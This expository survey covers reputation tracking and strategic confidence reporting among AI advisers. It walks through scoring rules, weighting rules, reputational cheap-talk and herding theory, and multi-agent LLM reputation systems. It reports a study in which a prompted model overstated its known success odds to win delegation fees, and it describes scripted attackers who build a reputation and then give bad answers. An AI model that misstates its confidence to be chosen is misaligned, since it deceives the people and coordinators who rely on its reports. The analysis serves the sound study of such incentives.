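# Reputation tracking and honest confidence reports among AI agents

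## Stated confidence, track records and the question at issue

In a multi-agent system, several AI agents work on a shared problem and pass messages to one another. Often, a coordinator (a program, a language model or a person) puts a question to several advisers and must settle on one answer. Each adviser replies with an answer and a number for how sure it is. Later, when a test suite runs or the predicted event happens, the coordinator learns which answers were right, and it can remember this the next time it asks. Suppose one adviser privately puts the chance that its answer is right at 70%. It can report 70%, or it can report a different number, such as 90% or 55%. The question is how the coordinator's memory of past answers affects which number the adviser reports.

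*MARGIN* (Armstrong, 2026) describes a working system much like this. A pool of 18 language models answers programming, factual and mathematical questions, and a coordinator records how often each model is right at each level of stated confidence. The coordinator needs this record because a model that reports 90% confidence can be less reliable than one that reports 70%. On BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, models with higher average confidence tended to be less accurate. When one model got a task right and another got it wrong, picking the more confident of the two did worse than a coin toss. Adjusting each model's stated confidence based on its track record raised the share of correct selections by 4.3 and 14.0 percentage points on two of three programming benchmarks.

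The models in that pool kept no memory between tasks and never saw what the coordinator had recorded about them, so their reports could not respond to the record. Armstrong did not study strategic adaptation. The assumption that reports don't respond to the record fails once advisers know about their record, or once training rewards them for outcomes that depend on it.

### What an adviser believes and what it reports

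An adviser's *private belief* is the probability it assigns to being right. Its *confidence report* is the probability it states to the *listener*, the agent or person who receives the advice and decides how far to rely on it. *Distortion* is the part of the gap between belief and report that incentives cause. If an adviser believes it is 70% likely to be right but reports 90% because confident advisers get more work, the distortion is 20 percentage points.

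The restriction to incentives matters because language models also misstate their confidence for many other reasons, so overconfidence alone does not show that an adviser is being strategic. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces much of the inflation to a small set of internal components that raise the stated number whether or not the answer is correct; adjusting only the top ten brought large gains. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that in Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, the internal direction that predicts accuracy is almost at right angles to the one that predicts stated confidence. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the tone of a prompt can raise a model's stated confidence without bringing it any closer to the model's internal probabilities.

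Telling a model its true odds of success makes it possible to separate distortion from ignorance. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) did this with gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025. The prompt described a user who could either do a task herself or delegate it to the model, and who paid the model a fee whenever she delegated, even if it then failed. It gave the model's true chance of success, either 0.85 or 0.15, and asked the model to report one of those two figures. The model reported 0.85 on 98% of the tasks where that was the true chance and on 56% of the tasks where the true chance was 0.15. Ignorance cannot explain the false reports, since the prompt contained the right number. But the prompt also told the model that it was "strategic", that its signal need not match the truth and that it should maximize its payoff. The result shows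 that a model can know its odds and misreport them when its instructions encourage it to, but the 56% figure is a poor guide to how often an ordinary adviser would do so.

People do something similar with less prodding. Hertz, Palminteri and colleagues (2017), in *Neural computations underpinning the strategic management of influence in advice giving*, showed advisers a grid of black and white squares for half a second. The ratio of the colors gave the odds that a coin was in a black or a white urn, and each adviser then competed with a rival to guide a client's choice. Advisers stated more confidence than the grid supported, and overstated it further when the client was following the rival. Some of the general overconfidence may be honest misreading of a grid seen so briefly, but the increase when advisers were ignored is harder to explain that way.

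On real questions nobody can supply the true odds, so an experimenter has to compare reports made with and without the incentive. Arghal and colleagues asked the same model multiple-choice mathematics questions, once plainly and once inside the delegation game. Asked plainly, the model reported an average confidence of 0.822 and was right 72.6% of the time, a gap of about 0.10. Inside the game the gap was 0.19. Only the increase might be distortion from the incentive, and even that may be an overestimate, because the game prompt was much longer and asked the model to think through the user's reactions before it answered.

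### Calibration and discrimination

*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. If an adviser is well calibrated, 70% of the claims it makes at 70% confidence are true. *Discrimination* is how much higher its stated confidence is on right answers than on wrong ones. An adviser can have either without the other. One that gets 70 questions in 100 right and says 70% every time is perfectly calibrated, but a listener can't use its reports to tell which 30 answers are wrong. Another might say 95% on each of its 70 right answers and 85% on each of its 30 wrong ones. It is badly calibrated because its confidence averages 92%, but a listener with a record of past rounds can learn to accept the answers given at 95% and reject those given at 85%.

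Researchers measure calibration and discrimination separately. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) measures calibration with expected calibration error, which sorts reports into bins by confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and the share correct in each bin, and averages the differences, giving fuller bins more weight. It measures discrimination with the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly picked right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one (guessing gives 0.5). *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026) uses simpler measures: the average difference between confidence and accuracy, and the trial-by-trial correlation between them.

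Losing the second property is more worrying. In the mathematics test by Arghal and colleagues, the model's average confidence was 0.285 higher on right answers than on wrong ones when the researchers asked it plainly, but only 0.139 higher inside the game. A listener who knows that an adviser exaggerates can mark its numbers down, but that does not restore the lost difference in confidence between right and wrong answers.

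### When honesty gives the best score

Meteorologists had to judge stated probabilities long before AI researchers did. Brier wrote *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) at the US Weather Bureau, after half a century of argument over how to grade forecasts. One long-standing objection was that the forecast that scored best under an arbitrary system might not be the best forecast. The Brier score, named after the paper's author, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim was right and 0 if it was wrong, so lower scores are better.

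For the adviser whose private belief is 0.7, the possible reports compare as follows.

| Report | Score if right | Score if wrong | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The last column weights the scores for the two outcomes by the adviser's own probabilities. For a report of 0.9, the sum is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. In general, an adviser with private belief *p* that reports *q* has an expected score of *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which rearranges to *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The first term comes from the adviser's uncertainty and doesn't depend on its report. The second is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero only when *q* = *p*.

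A scoring formula is a *proper scoring rule* if stating one's private belief gives the best expected score. Without the squaring, the penalty would be the plain distance between report and outcome, and the formula would not be proper. An adviser whose belief is 0.7 would then expect a penalty of 0.42 from an honest report and 0.30 from claiming certainty, so it would do best to claim certainty. The logarithmic score is also proper. Damani and colleagues list it beside the Brier score, and they build the Brier score into the reward for training a language model.

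This holds only while the score is the adviser's whole payoff. Suppose the adviser also gains from being chosen, heeded or given more weight (its *selection benefit*). Reporting 0.9 when it believes 0.7 worsens its expected Brier score by 0.04. If being chosen is worth 0.10 on the same scale, and the bolder report raises the chance of being chosen by 50 percentage points, the adviser gains an expected 0.05, which outweighs the penalty. Smaller exaggerations are penalized much less, because the penalty grows with the square of the misstatement. Reporting 0.75 worsens the expected score by only 0.0025. Arghal and colleagues cite earlier work on forecasting in which guarantees of truthful reporting fail once the forecaster has a stake in the decision that follows. Their own delegation game has no scoring rule, so the agent's only reason for restraint is what the user will think of it next time.

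### What a listener may be tracking

*Tracking* means linking an adviser's reports and results across rounds through a persistent identity. *Reputation* is the listener's current estimate of the adviser, based on that record. Designers are often vague about what it estimates. *DART* (2026), a framework for teams of language-model agents, gives each agent one score between 0 and 1 for long-term reliability. *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) updates a similar score from the quality and punctuality of finished tasks. A single score like this can mix up ability, honesty and usefulness, even though rewarding each one encourages different behavior.

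An adviser's ability is the quality of its information and judgment, and its honesty is whether its reports match its private beliefs. An adviser that is right 55% of the time and says so is honest but weak, while one that is right 90% of the time and always claims 99% may be able but bluffing. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) draws on a tradition of trust models that separate belief in a partner's competence from belief in its willingness to cooperate. The user in *The Confidence Game* likewise holds separate probabilities that the agent is honest and that it is able, and the same event can raise one and lower the other. If every strategic agent always claims high confidence, an agent that admits to low confidence shows that it is honest. It also reveals that it drew a hard task, which happens more often to less able agents.

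An adviser's usefulness is how much it improves the listener's decision. An adviser that is always right but repeats what four equally good colleagues have said adds very little. *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh, 2025) describes a system that tracks something close to this. After each question, the system rewards or penalizes the whole team, splits the reward by each agent's contribution to the final answer, and adjusts the agent's future weight to match. When agents answer independently, the contribution can be a Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages what an agent adds over all the groups it could have joined. When they talk to one another first, a language model judges each agent's contribution. The system hides the contribution scores from the agents "to prevent strategic gaming".

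### Prompted models, trained models and people

Tracking can change a report only by affecting the adviser, and it does this differently in three settings. In the first, a *prompted model* is told in its instructions that a listener is keeping a record. Its weights don't change, so any distortion comes from reasoning about the described situation or from imitating how advisers behave in such situations. *The Confidence Game* studies this setting. Changing what the model was told to work out before reporting changed which features of the game affected its reports.

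A *trained model* goes through many rounds in which its reward depends on what the listener did with its advice. Reports that led to more reward become more common, even if the model is never told about the record and does not represent the listener at all. The Brier-score training by Damani and colleagues does not use this kind of reward, since it has no listener choosing among advisers.

*Human experts* have careers, pride and years of feedback, and economists wrote the theory mostly with them in mind. Money is only part of what motivates them. Hertz and colleagues paid online participants each time the client chose them, but paid the laboratory and brain-scanner groups a fixed sum. Across the pooled groups, advisers still exaggerated their confidence more when the client ignored them. A language model may or may not have picked up the same habit from human text. Results from people can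 suggest predictions about models, but they are a weak substitute for testing the models.

### Two opposed expectations

Many designers expect reputation tracking to discourage false confidence. *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration* argues that agents with better reputations receive more tasks, so an agent that cares about its long-run payoff has a natural incentive to behave well. Applied to confidence, the argument is that errors accumulate. An adviser that says 90% on a hundred questions where it believes 70% will be right about 70 times, and a listener who keeps count will notice that this is about 20 fewer than the stated confidence implied.

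There is good evidence that listeners can penalize advisers who are confident and wrong. In *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013), 184 people guessed strangers' weights from ten photographs with help from a fictional adviser, and learned the true weight after each of the first five. Advisers who were confident and wrong received an average credibility rating of 2.23, compared with 2.84 for those who were hesitant and wrong and 4.00 for those who were confident and right. Some advisers also seem to anticipate the penalty. *Fool Me Once* (Cooper, Hamman and Weber, 2020) found that leaders in a laboratory investment game protected their credibility by holding back recommendations to invest that might have profited them.

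The opposite expectation is that tracking leads agents to use their reports to look good. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) analyzes an expert who wants others to think its information is accurate. In the model, the listener sees the report and later sees what happened. Even so, the expert typically does not want to reveal what it observed, and in equilibrium only part of its information gets through. This is because the report is also evidence about the expert. If well-informed experts tend to be sure, an honest report of 70% can make the expert look less able, which gives it a reason to report something else. It won't necessarily report a higher number, because the best choice depends on what the listener would take as a sign of ability.

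For reputation to discourage overconfidence, listeners must also check advisers' claims, and they do so inconsistently. When Sah and colleagues withheld the true weights in a second experiment, confident advisers earned more credibility than hesitant ones (3.54 against 3.20) whether or not they were right. When participants could buy feedback on each of five photographs, they checked confident advisers less, buying feedback 0.63 times on average, compared with 1.58 times for hesitant advisers. Zonca and colleagues found that even people who had explicit descriptions of an adviser's accuracy and confidence habits failed to apply them consistently from one decision to the next.

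Language models can also be too lenient with dishonest speakers. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulated markets in which model "experts" sold treatments to model "consumers" who could not judge what they needed. Repeated dealings did little to reduce dishonesty, because the consumers did not penalize it. Among experts instructed to care about overall efficiency, reputation reduced overcharging and undertreatment but increased overtreatment.

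The two expectations are compatible in principle, since a track record can punish wild claims and still reward small misstatements of confidence. For the adviser who is 70% confident, the first depends on how heavily a wrong answer stated at 90% will count against it later, and the second depends on what the listener concludes from hearing 70%.

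## Working out what a track record rewards

Whether an adviser who is 70% confident benefits from saying so depends on how the listener uses past reports and outcomes to decide how much to trust it. Some listeners ignore stated confidence once they know who was right. Others use it to set how much weight the adviser gets in future, or compare it with how often the adviser was right. The adviser's best report can be different under each of these rules.

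### Counting right answers

The simplest rule keeps a running average of how often the adviser has been right. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used two versions as baselines for a system that combines answers from ten language-model agents. One adds 0.85 of the old score to 0.15 of the latest answer's quality, so after ten more tasks an answer has about a fifth of its initial influence. The other, Beta reputation, starts each agent with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, adds the real results, and uses the share of successes as the score. Seven right answers and three wrong ones give a score of 8/12, or 0.67. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) describes Cairn, a rating system for agents that uses a Beta model in which old evidence gradually loses weight.

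Neither baseline formula uses stated confidence. The adviser with seven right answers in ten scores 0.67 whether it said 70% or 99% each time. If the listener also ignores confidence when it chooses whom to follow, the adviser has no reason to distort its reports. But if the listener builds the record from accuracy and uses stated confidence to pick today's answer, exaggerating makes the adviser more likely to be chosen without lowering its later score.

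### Updating a belief about ability

A Bayesian listener assigns probabilities to the adviser's possible levels of ability and revises them after each outcome. Suppose it thinks the adviser is equally likely to be able (right 90% of the time) or weak (right 50% of the time). A right answer raises the probability that the adviser is able from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.7 = 0.64. A wrong answer lowers it to 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.3 = 0.17.

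In the formula that Ottaviani and Sørensen use, the report matters as well as the outcome:

P(*t* | *m*, *x*) = P(*t*) × P(*m* | *x*, *t*) / P(*m* | *x*)

Here *t* is the adviser's ability, *m* is the message and *x* is the outcome. P(*m* | *x*, *t*) is the probability that an adviser of ability *t* would send message *m* when the outcome is *x*. The listener cannot observe this probability, so it has to guess how advisers turn what they know into reports.

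The listener's guess about how advisers report confidence strongly affects how a right answer changes an adviser's reputation. Suppose the listener expects able advisers to say 90% on six in ten of their right answers and 70% on the rest, and weak advisers to say 90% on only two in ten of theirs. A right answer at 90% then raises the probability that the adviser is able to 0.84, while a right answer at 70% lowers it slightly, to 0.47. If the listener instead expects weak advisers to say 90% as often as able ones, a right answer at either confidence level gives a probability of 0.64. Advisers can respond to these expectations, so finding reports and expectations that are consistent with each other requires an equilibrium analysis.

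### Multiplying weights by stated probabilities

A listener can avoid guessing about experts' strategies by taking every report at face value. Under the rule that Bayarri and DeGroot studied in 1988 and 1989, the listener multiplies each expert's weight by the probability that the expert gave to what happened, then rescales all the weights to add up to 1. Before rescaling, an expert who gave an event a 70% chance keeps 0.7 of its weight if the event happens and 0.3 if it doesn't. This would be Bayes' rule if the reports were honest statements of competing theories. But experts who want a high weight have reasons to report something other than their true beliefs. In *Optimal Reporting of Predictions*, Bayarri and DeGroot (1989) worked out what these experts should report.

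Take an adviser with a share *w* of the total weight and one rival with the rest. Both state a probability for the same claim; the rival says 0.5 and the adviser says *q*. The adviser's new share will be

- *wq* / (*wq* + 0.5(1 − *w*)) if the claim is true
- *w*(1 − *q*) / (*w*(1 − *q*) + 0.5(1 − *w*)) if it is false.

An adviser who believes 0.7 and wants the largest expected share maximizes 0.7 times the first expression plus 0.3 times the second. Setting the slope to zero gives

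*q* = [1 + (1 − *k*)(1 − *w*)/(2*w*)] / (1 + *k*), where *k* = √(0.3/0.7) ≈ 0.655.

Where the formula gives more than 1, the best report is 1.

| Current share | Best report | Expected share at best report | Expected share if honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.127 | 0.113 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.521 | 0.521 |
| 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.904 | 0.902 |

An adviser with a small share barely affects the total, so its new share is nearly proportional to the probability it gave to the truth. Raising its report therefore gains it about as much if the claim is true as it loses if the claim is false. Since the adviser thinks the claim is more likely to be true, its best report is certainty. An adviser with a 0.9 share hedges, because claiming certainty would raise its share only to 0.95 if it was right and cut it to zero if it was wrong. The same rule therefore leads advisers to exaggerate or understate their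 confidence, depending on their current share. In this example, certainty is the best report for any share below about 0.21, and exact honesty is best only at a share of about 0.52.

Exaggeration raises the low-standing adviser's expected share by about 13%, while understatement raises the dominant adviser's by only about 0.3%, which is probably too little to matter in practice.

The best report also depends on the rival's report. If the rival says 0.9 instead of 0.5, the best report is 0.11 for an adviser with a share of 0.1 and 0.81 for one with a share of 0.9. The low-standing adviser exaggerates its disagreement with the rival, while the dominant adviser moves towards the rival. If the rival says 0.7, honesty is best at every share. So when the rival says 0.5, low standing leads to overconfidence only because the rival is less sure of the claim.

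These figures cover only the adviser's weight after the next round. Under a multiplicative rule, an adviser whose weight reaches zero can never recover it, so an adviser that values later rounds should stop short of certainty. The figures also depend on how the adviser's payoff varies with its weight. Bayarri and DeGroot identify the only payoffs from weight that make honesty optimal in every case. With two advisers, one such payoff is the logarithm of the ratio of the adviser's weight to the other's, because the adviser's stated probability then receives a logarithmic score.

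Other listeners update weights by a penalty. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) analyzes the standard method from machine learning, which multiplies each weight by 1 − *η* × loss, where *η* sets how fast the listener learns. As when experts are scored directly, using the Brier score as the loss leads them to report honestly, while using the plain distance between report and outcome leads them to claim certainty.

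Scoring experts by plain distance can also hide what they collectively know. Roughgarden and Schrijvers describe one expert who believes an event is 49% likely and another who is certain of it. The first expects the best score from reporting 0 and the second from reporting 1, so the listener sees a tie even though their beliefs together clearly favor the event. When they wrote, FiveThirtyEight, an American election-forecasting site, based its pollster ratings mainly on this kind of loss.

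The guarantee of honesty for the Brier version assumes that experts want to maximize their absolute weight. If they want a larger share of the total weight instead, their best reports are again slightly distorted. Against the rival who says 0.5, with *η* at 0.25, the best reports at shares of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 are about 0.70, 0.68 and 0.67. This range is still much narrower than the range from 1.0 to 0.62 when weights are multiplied by stated probabilities.

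### Testing calibration

A listener might check the adviser's calibration instead of using weights. In *Costly miscalibration*, Guo and Shmaya (2021) model this as a penalty on the sender. They take the distance between what each message claims and how often the claim is true, average these distances according to how often the sender uses each message, and multiply the average by a number that sets the penalty's severity. Their real-world example is Redfin, a property website whose "hot" label means that a home has at least a 70% chance of an accepted offer within two weeks. They tracked 2,150 homes with this label around Chicago and found that 53.1% had an accepted offer in that time.

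The test catches Redfin but not an adviser that always reports its own average accuracy, even though this gives the listener no information about the question at hand. An adviser may do this to be followed more often. Suppose it is 90% confident on half its questions and 50% confident on the other half, and the listener can turn to a backup that is right 65% of the time. If the adviser reports honestly, the listener follows it on the 90% questions, uses the backup on the others, and is right 77.5% of the time. If the adviser always says 70%, the listener follows it on every question and is right only 70% of the time. The adviser has doubled how often the listener follows it without making any miscalibrated claims. Raising the penalty for miscalibration would not help, since the adviser never incurs it. Guo and Shmaya prove more generally that when this penalty is large enough, the sender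 can do about as well as if it could commit in advance to the reporting strategy that suited it best. A proper scoring rule does distinguish the two strategies in this example, with an expected Brier score of 0.17 for honest reports and 0.21 for the constant report.

On a finite record, calibration measures can favor an uninformative adviser over an honest one. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, show that on the measures in use before their work, replacing every report with the average report never worsens the score and often improves it. In one example, the true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. An honest adviser states each one exactly, so no two reports are alike and the observed frequency for each rests on a single outcome. The adviser's expected calibration error is therefore at least 1/3, however long the record. An adviser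 who always says 50% has an error that shrinks towards zero as the record grows. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) notes that when outcomes arrive one at a time, a forecaster can also cheat by basing its predictions on past outcomes to lower its measured error.

Hartline and colleagues propose a measure that removes the incentive to lie when the listener grades a whole batch at once. It splits the reports into two groups at a threshold, sums the differences between report and outcome in each group, and adds the squares of the two sums. It then divides by the square of the number of reports and averages the result over all thresholds. For the adviser with beliefs of 0.9 and 0.5, honest reporting gives an expected error of 0.17/*T* over *T* answers, and always saying 70% gives 0.21/*T*. The measure therefore ranks honest reporting higher, as the Brier score does.

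### How language models track their peers

When the listener is a language model, it may not follow any of these formulas. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, first tested whether models use a peer's history at all. They gave small models five past rounds from two peers, one always right and one always wrong, and trained the models on the accuracy of their final answers. At test time they swapped the peers, so the one with the perfect record was now wrong. A listener that relied on the record should have done much worse. But when Qwen 2.5-3B could read the peers' reasoning, its accuracy fell only from 86.5% to 81.1% on mathematics and rose from 86.5% to 89.2% on programming. It had mostly learned to judge the current answers and ignore the history.

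Epistemic Context Learning, their remedy, separates the two jobs. In the first stage, the model receives only the history, writes a profile of the peers and names the most reliable one; training rewards it for naming the right one. In the second stage, it receives the profile, the new question and the peers' current answers. When the researchers added the naming reward to ordinary one-stage training, with peers giving bare answers, accuracy on mathematics fell from 73.0% to 62.2%, because the model found cues in the current round that predicted the reliable peer. With two stages, accuracy was 81.1%. In a harder test, where one peer was always right and three argued for subtly wrong answers, Qwen 3-4B scored 82.2% on a set of general-knowledge questions, compared with 70.0% for the same model trained without the history.

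The peers in these controlled tests were much easier to tell apart than real advisers are likely to be. If one adviser is right 80% of the time and another 70%, the better one will be strictly ahead only about half the time after five rounds, and about 94% of the time after a hundred. Learning to trust the record also makes the listener vulnerable to a reliable peer's mistakes. When the researchers made that peer wrong, the accuracy of Gemini 3 Flash using this method fell by more than 40%. The training rewards the listener for picking out one best peer, so trust goes roughly to whichever peer ranks first. The reward does not depend on whether a peer's stated confidence matched its results.

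MiniRep, Zhang and colleagues' system, checks each current answer before relying on the history of the agent that gave it. It scores the answer by how far other agents agree with it and by the verdict of a small verifier model, and a separate detector looks for signs of manipulation. Using these results, the system adjusts the weight each agent gets from its history. It also limits the combined influence of agents that run on the same underlying model, and selects seven of the ten agents to decide the answer. Afterwards it updates separate records of each agent's long-term quality, recent quality and suspicious behavior.

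On competition mathematics, MiniRep was right 66.75% of the time, 7.5 percentage points above the best alternative. When three agents were malicious, it averaged 61.95%, compared with 54.37%. Results on other tasks were mixed, and on programming without attackers it did slightly worse than a simple equal vote. In eight other programming tests, attackers behaved well until they had built a reputation, then began giving bad answers. MiniRep beat the best alternative in five of these tests, tied in two and lost in one.

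The system does not see the true answers, so it bases quality scores on agreement and a verifier's estimate. An agent that is right when most others are wrong can therefore lose reputation, which gives agents a reason to give the answer they expect from the others. The experiment could not show whether agents would do this, because every method processed the same stored answers and the attackers followed scripts.

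*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes RepuNet, a system that prompts agents to judge each other's reputations without a formula. Each agent describes its partners in words and scores them from −1 to 1, then revises both after each encounter or piece of gossip. Agents use these judgments to choose whom to keep dealing with. In a prisoner's dilemma, a resource-sharing problem and an investment game, RepuNet prevented the collapse in cooperation that occurred without it, as cooperative agents formed clusters and cut off exploitative ones. The agents also preferred to pass on good news about others, which might inflate reputations.

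These games measured cooperation, so they provide little direct evidence about honest confidence. But each agent also keeps a *self-reputation*, its own view of how others see it, which the designers hoped would lead it to behave well. Unlike the models in Armstrong's pool, an adviser with a self-reputation has a reason within its own context to adjust its reports to the listener's memory.

### When the agent behind the name changes

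All these rules assume that the adviser who earned the record is the one now giving advice. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, argue that this assumption fails for language-model agents. An agent combines model weights, a prompt, tools, memory and the code that connects them, and its operator can replace any of these while keeping the name, so the record then describes an agent that no longer exists. An operator can also drop a damaged name and start again, or copy a trusted agent and alter the copy. Even without changes, a model with fixed weights does not learn from a penalty unless the penalty appears in its context. Hu and colleagues conclude that reputation is "structurally inapplicable" to such agents and prefer controls that constrain and monitor behavior as it happens.

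Open markets show some evidence of the problem. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined ERC-8004 agent registries on three blockchains. ERC-8004 is a standard for recording agents' identities and feedback. Most registered identities were placeholders with no working agent behind them, and the study found widespread manipulation of reputations through fake identities on all three chains. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) makes the economic argument that when starting again is cheap enough, losing a reputation may not discipline an agent.

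Whether an adviser benefits from exaggerating its confidence can depend on how long the listener connects it with its past reports. Suppose the adviser gains 0.05 today from an exaggerated report and loses 0.01 in every later round in which the listener still connects it with that report. If the connection survives each round with probability *s*, the expected future loss is 0.01 × *s*/(1 − *s*). This loss is 0.09 at *s* = 0.9, which outweighs the gain, but only 0.04 at *s* = 0.8, and in that case the adviser does better by exaggerating.

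Letting advisers take new names easily is especially harmful under the rule that multiplies weights by stated probabilities. A newcomer usually starts with a small share of the weight, and the rule encourages the boldest reports when that share is small. The risk of losing all its weight would normally restrain an adviser, but that risk matters little if it can return under another name.

Still, "structurally inapplicable" seems too strong for a team that runs its own agents. Such a team knows when it changes a model or prompt, so it can link each record to a configuration and discount old results after a change. Hu and colleagues doubt that any identity scheme could follow every change in real time, including changes to an agent's context, and they are probably right about agents that outsiders control. Even within one team, frequent resets leave records too short to distinguish an adviser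 who is right 80% of the time from one who is right 70% of the time.

Tracking can also distort an agent's reports when the agent doesn't remember its penalties. Hu and colleagues reject punishing the operator as a substitute for punishing the agent, but operators can respond to rewards even if nobody punishes them. If agents that state high confidence win more tasks, an operator who notices can rewrite the prompt to make the next version sound more certain.

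## Predicting the distortion when advisers are judged on ability

The early theory concerned managers choosing investments rather than advisers stating probabilities. In *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Scharfstein and Stein (1990) showed that managers who worry about their standing in the labor market may copy other managers' investments and ignore their own useful information. Economists call this *reputational herding*, which means moving one's decisions or reports towards what others already expect in order to look able. It wastes information but can be rational for the manager.

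In their model two managers decide in turn, and able managers tend to see the same things. Suppose each manager is equally likely to be able or weak, and a project is equally likely to be good or bad. An able manager's information is right 80% of the time, and two able managers always receive the same information. A weak manager's information is a coin toss. The market later learns whether the project was good. If it expects both managers to act on what they see, it will assign these probabilities to the second manager being able:

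| Second manager | Turns out right | Turns out wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the first | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Disagrees with the first | 0.53 | 0.13 |

The second manager looks better if she agrees with the first, whatever the outcome, so she copies the first and disregards her own information. A shared mistake does little damage to her reputation, because two able managers would also have been wrong together. This argument only partly applies to advisers that run on the same language model. Their errors are probably correlated, but the argument holds only if the correlation is stronger among more able advisers.

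Scharfstein and Stein thought that herding required this correlation. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that herding requires it only in degenerate cases. If the managers' information is independent, the market judges the second manager only on whether she was right. In the example, the first manager's decision to invest raises the probability that the project is good from 50% to 65%, and contrary information from the second manager brings it back to exactly 50%. If the initial probability were even slightly above 50%, she would be more likely to be right by copying the first manager, despite her own information. This herding comes from what everyone already expects, which can also distort the reports of an adviser who speaks alone.

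### One expert and two signals

In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen analyze a game in which a single expert privately receives a signal about the state of the world. Abler experts receive more informative signals. The expert then sends a message, which need not be true and has no direct effect on the expert's payoff (hence "cheap talk"). The expert's entire payoff is the listener's belief about its ability after the listener compares the message with the outcome. In the basic version, the expert doesn't know its own ability.

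Suppose the state and the expert's signal are each either high or low. With probability *t*, the expert's ability, the signal equals the true state; otherwise it is a coin toss. The signal is therefore right with probability *t* + (1 − *t*)/2 = (1 + *t*)/2. If the average ability of experts is *E*, their average accuracy is *a* = (1 + *E*)/2.

If the listener expects honesty, a correct report raises the expert's reputation and a wrong one lowers it, by the same amounts in either state. The expert therefore wants to report whichever state it considers more likely. Let *q* be the prior probability of the high state, which the expert and the listener share. After a low signal, the expert puts the probability of the high state at

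*q*(1 − *a*) / [*q*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *q*)*a*].

This is no more than one half if *q* ≤ *a*. The same reasoning for a high signal gives *q* ≥ 1 − *a*. Honesty is possible only if both conditions hold:

(1 − *E*)/2 ≤ *q* ≤ (1 + *E*)/2.

With *E* = 0.6, signals are right 80% of the time and the range of priors that allows honest reporting runs from 0.2 to 0.8. At a prior of 0.85, an expert with a low signal still considers the high state 59% likely, so it hides the signal. If half of all experts have ability 0.9 and half have 0.3, this expert can expect the listener to assign a probability of 0.32 to its having ability 0.9 if it reports the low signal, and 0.40 if it claims a high one.

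Outside the range, a rational listener knows that the expert would say "high" whatever the expert saw, so the listener learns nothing from the message about the state or the expert.

The same private belief can therefore lead to different reports. An adviser that believes a program is 70% likely to pass its tests may have started from a prior of 0.37 and seen a favorable signal. That prior is within the range where it can report honestly. But if it started from a prior of about 0.9 and saw an unfavorable signal, it wants to look like an adviser that saw a favorable one, which would be 97% confident. An adviser that sees a favorable signal about a program everyone expects to fail has the opposite incentive, to sound as pessimistic as the listener. Reputational herding can thus look like overconfidence or underconfidence. To predict which, a designer needs to know what the listener expected.

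### Why honesty fails more generally

Honest reporting looks easier than it is when there are only two signals, because the expert can only tell the truth or claim the opposite, and a small temptation is not enough to make it switch. With a continuous range of signals, it can shade its report slightly. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that honest reporting then fails in almost every case, even over a narrow range of signals. Where it does hold, an arbitrarily small change in the prior or in how the expert values reputation can destroy it. If signals are informative about ability, some are better to have than others, and the expert wants to pretend it received one of those.

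This distortion has exceptions, most of them rather special. If reports reveal nothing about ability, the expert has no reason to lie. The expert also reports honestly when the signal is either exactly right or a random draw from a continuum, because any other report has no chance of matching the truth. An adviser asked for a twelve-digit number is close to this case. Experts are also honest when all states are equally likely and lie on a circle, because there is no expected answer to move towards. A payment schedule that exactly offsets the incentive to shade reports would restore honesty, but it would have to be fitted to the expert's signals and the listener's prior.

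The incentive usually pulls reports towards what the listener expects. Suppose the expert is estimating a quantity whose prior is centered on 50, and its signal is 80. If the prior and the signal are equally precise and both follow bell curves, the expert's own best estimate is 65. The listener will think better of an expert whose signal turns out close to the truth, so the expert does best to claim a signal of 65, which avoids making its signal look noisy. A listener who takes this claim at face value will average it with the prior again and arrive at 57.5.

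Adding more experts does not change this by itself. Each expert behaves as it would alone if all of them report simultaneously, their signals are independent, and each one's payoff is an average over the possible abilities of the group. A prize for the expert with the highest reputation does not meet the condition on payoffs.

### Why only coarse messages survive

Because the listener can anticipate shading, its lasting effect is a loss of detail. In *Professional advice*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) study signals that run from −1 to 1, where the sign gives the direction of the evidence and the size gives its strength. If the prior strongly favors one side, experts with almost any signal want to shade towards that side, and their reports convey no information. If the prior is more balanced, experts with strong signals on either side want to sound more moderate, and some information can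 survive. But an equilibrium in this model never has more than two informative messages, so the expert can communicate the direction of its evidence but not the strength.

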